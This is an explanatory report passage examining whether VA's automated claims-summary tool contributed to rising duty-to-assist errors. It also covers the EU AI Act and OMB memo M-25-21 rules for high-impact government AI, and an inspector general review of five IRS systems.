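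The law requires VA to help veterans obtain evidence, and a failure to do so is a duty-to-assist error. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, found that recorded duty-to-assist errors rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. In KSL's version of the investigation, a VA spokesman said there was "no evidence to suggest" that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the rise to a fourfold increase, from 2020 to 2026, in the denials veterans took to higher-level review. VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more reviews will uncover more errors even if claims processing hasn't changed.

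How much this explains depends on how fast reviews grew over the same years as the error count:

| Growth in reviews, fiscal 2021 to 2026 | Errors expected if the rate per review stayed the same | Increase in errors per review needed to reach 329,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold | 264,000 | 25% |
| Threefold | 198,000 | 66% |
| Twofold | 132,000 | 149% |

If volume grew fourfold, that growth would account for 198,000 of the 263,000 additional errors, or about three quarters. But VA's fourfold figure starts in 2020, a year before the error count, so volume may have grown less over the period the error count covers.

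Volume alone also can't explain why the share of cases reviewers sent back rose from 23% in fiscal 2021 to 35% in fiscal 2026. The spokesman did not respond to this point. The increase suggests that something else changed, but it may not have been the tool. Veterans and their lawyers may have become better at choosing which cases to appeal. A 2022 law on toxic exposure, the PACT Act, brought in many new claims and required examinations that staff could fail to order. The department also lost examiners, and *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links errors to pressure to decide claims faster. VA's published statistics don't separate human errors from automated ones.

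There is some direct evidence against the tool, so VA's statement that there is none is too strong. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the treatment records of a veteran whose asthma claim VA had refused without an asthma examination. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organization, that the tool often missed important evidence. But these examples don't show how often the tool fails, or whether staff would miss less without it. The veterans' lawyer John Niles also overstates the evidence when he says there can be "no doubt" that the tool contributes to the errors.

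VA also cites its accuracy rate, which was close to 94% in April 2026, the highest in two years but below its target of 96%. The sample includes approvals as well as denials, so the rate avoids the bias of counting only appeals. However, it measures accuracy per medical condition, so if errors are independent, a claim covering five conditions would be entirely correct only about 73% of the time (0.94⁵). The rate also combines claims that went through the tool with claims that didn't, so it could rise even if the tool made decisions less accurate on the claims it handled.

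VA could settle most of this with a direct comparison. For a condition that the tool covers, it could randomly send half of the new claims through the tool and have staff prepare the rest. Reviewers who didn't know how each claim was prepared would then check a random sample from each group against the full medical records, whether or not the veteran appealed. If 10% of the claims prepared by staff and 13% of the tool's contained an evidence error, about 1,800 claims from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a tool that handles up to 50,000 claims a month.

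VA could also use past data to help test whether the tool causes errors, because it extended the tool to different offices and conditions at different times. If the tool causes errors, they should increase for each condition soon after the tool starts covering it, but not for conditions it doesn't cover. Staff cuts or a rush to reduce the backlog would tend to affect both groups of conditions. The analysis would need audited samples of old claims rather than appeal counts, since the number of appeals changed over the same years.

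Raters could in principle correct a poor summary, as hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected poor scores. At the July hearing, a VA official said that a trained employee, not AI or automation, decides every disability claim. The errors raters can catch depend on whether they open the original records, because a busy rater can't tell from the summary alone that a diagnosis has been left out.

### What the law requires

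Under the European Union's AI Act, software is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The software must log events automatically, and agencies that use it must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The software must also be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must give its level of accuracy. It must be protected against errors and against inputs designed to mislead it.

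These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. For older systems that public authorities already use, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2, 2030. An official's power to stop a system will help only if the official learns that something is wrong, and logs record what the software did but not whether it was correct.

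In the United States, federal agencies already have comparable duties under memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House budget office, OMB. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. AI used to decide benefits or detect fraud is presumed to be high-impact, and a system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had 365 days to comply and must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless they grant a waiver. Limited pilots are exempt.

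The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules defined by people. That probably excludes the part of VA's death-benefit system that grants claims, but not necessarily the part that reads scanned documents. It would also exclude a simple rule engine like the one that produced Robodebt's false debts. The memorandum does not apply to state agencies, such as the one that runs Michigan's case reader.

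Its monitoring rule calls for testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its use. It doesn't specify a random audit sample, so an agency could monitor carefully for drift and still not know how many errors its system has missed since launch.

Compliance was uneven when the deadline passed on April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that VA had completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. NASA was still developing monitoring for its only high-impact use. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both of them versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them from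 the requirements. The change may have been correct, since Copilot is an office assistant.

### Five IRS systems

A review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration offers a closer look at practice. The report is dated September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service's *Treasury IG for Tax Administration* (2026). It examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) sets out the findings, which compare with the memorandum as follows:

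| Duty under M-25-21 | Finding for the five systems |
| --- | --- |
| Assess the impact before use | Two had no documented assessment; the other three had assessments done under older guidance |
| Describe the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose | Staff said they had checked the data, but only one system had records of testing |
| Comply by April 2026 or stop using the system | The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026 |

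The promised date is about seven months after the deadline. ExecutiveGov mentions no decision to switch off any of the five systems in the meantime. The IRS adopted its own AI policy in February 2026, but managers said in July that they were still waiting for Treasury guidance on how to apply the memorandum. The IRS policy requires the agency's official in charge of AI to set up processes for monitoring AI uses, including independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

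Staff may have done the work without recording it, but without records a later reviewer can't tell what they tested or repeat the test after the data changes. This matters because all five systems draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the managers acknowledged better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority. The IRS said it had introduced standard data checks on July 13.

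Five systems are also too few to represent an agency that listed 225 AI uses in December 2025. The inspector general's findings, as reported, concern the systems' documentation, not the accuracy of their choices. Even complete documentation would not show how many incorrect tax returns the systems fail to select. To estimate that, the IRS would have to audit a random sample of the returns they did not select.
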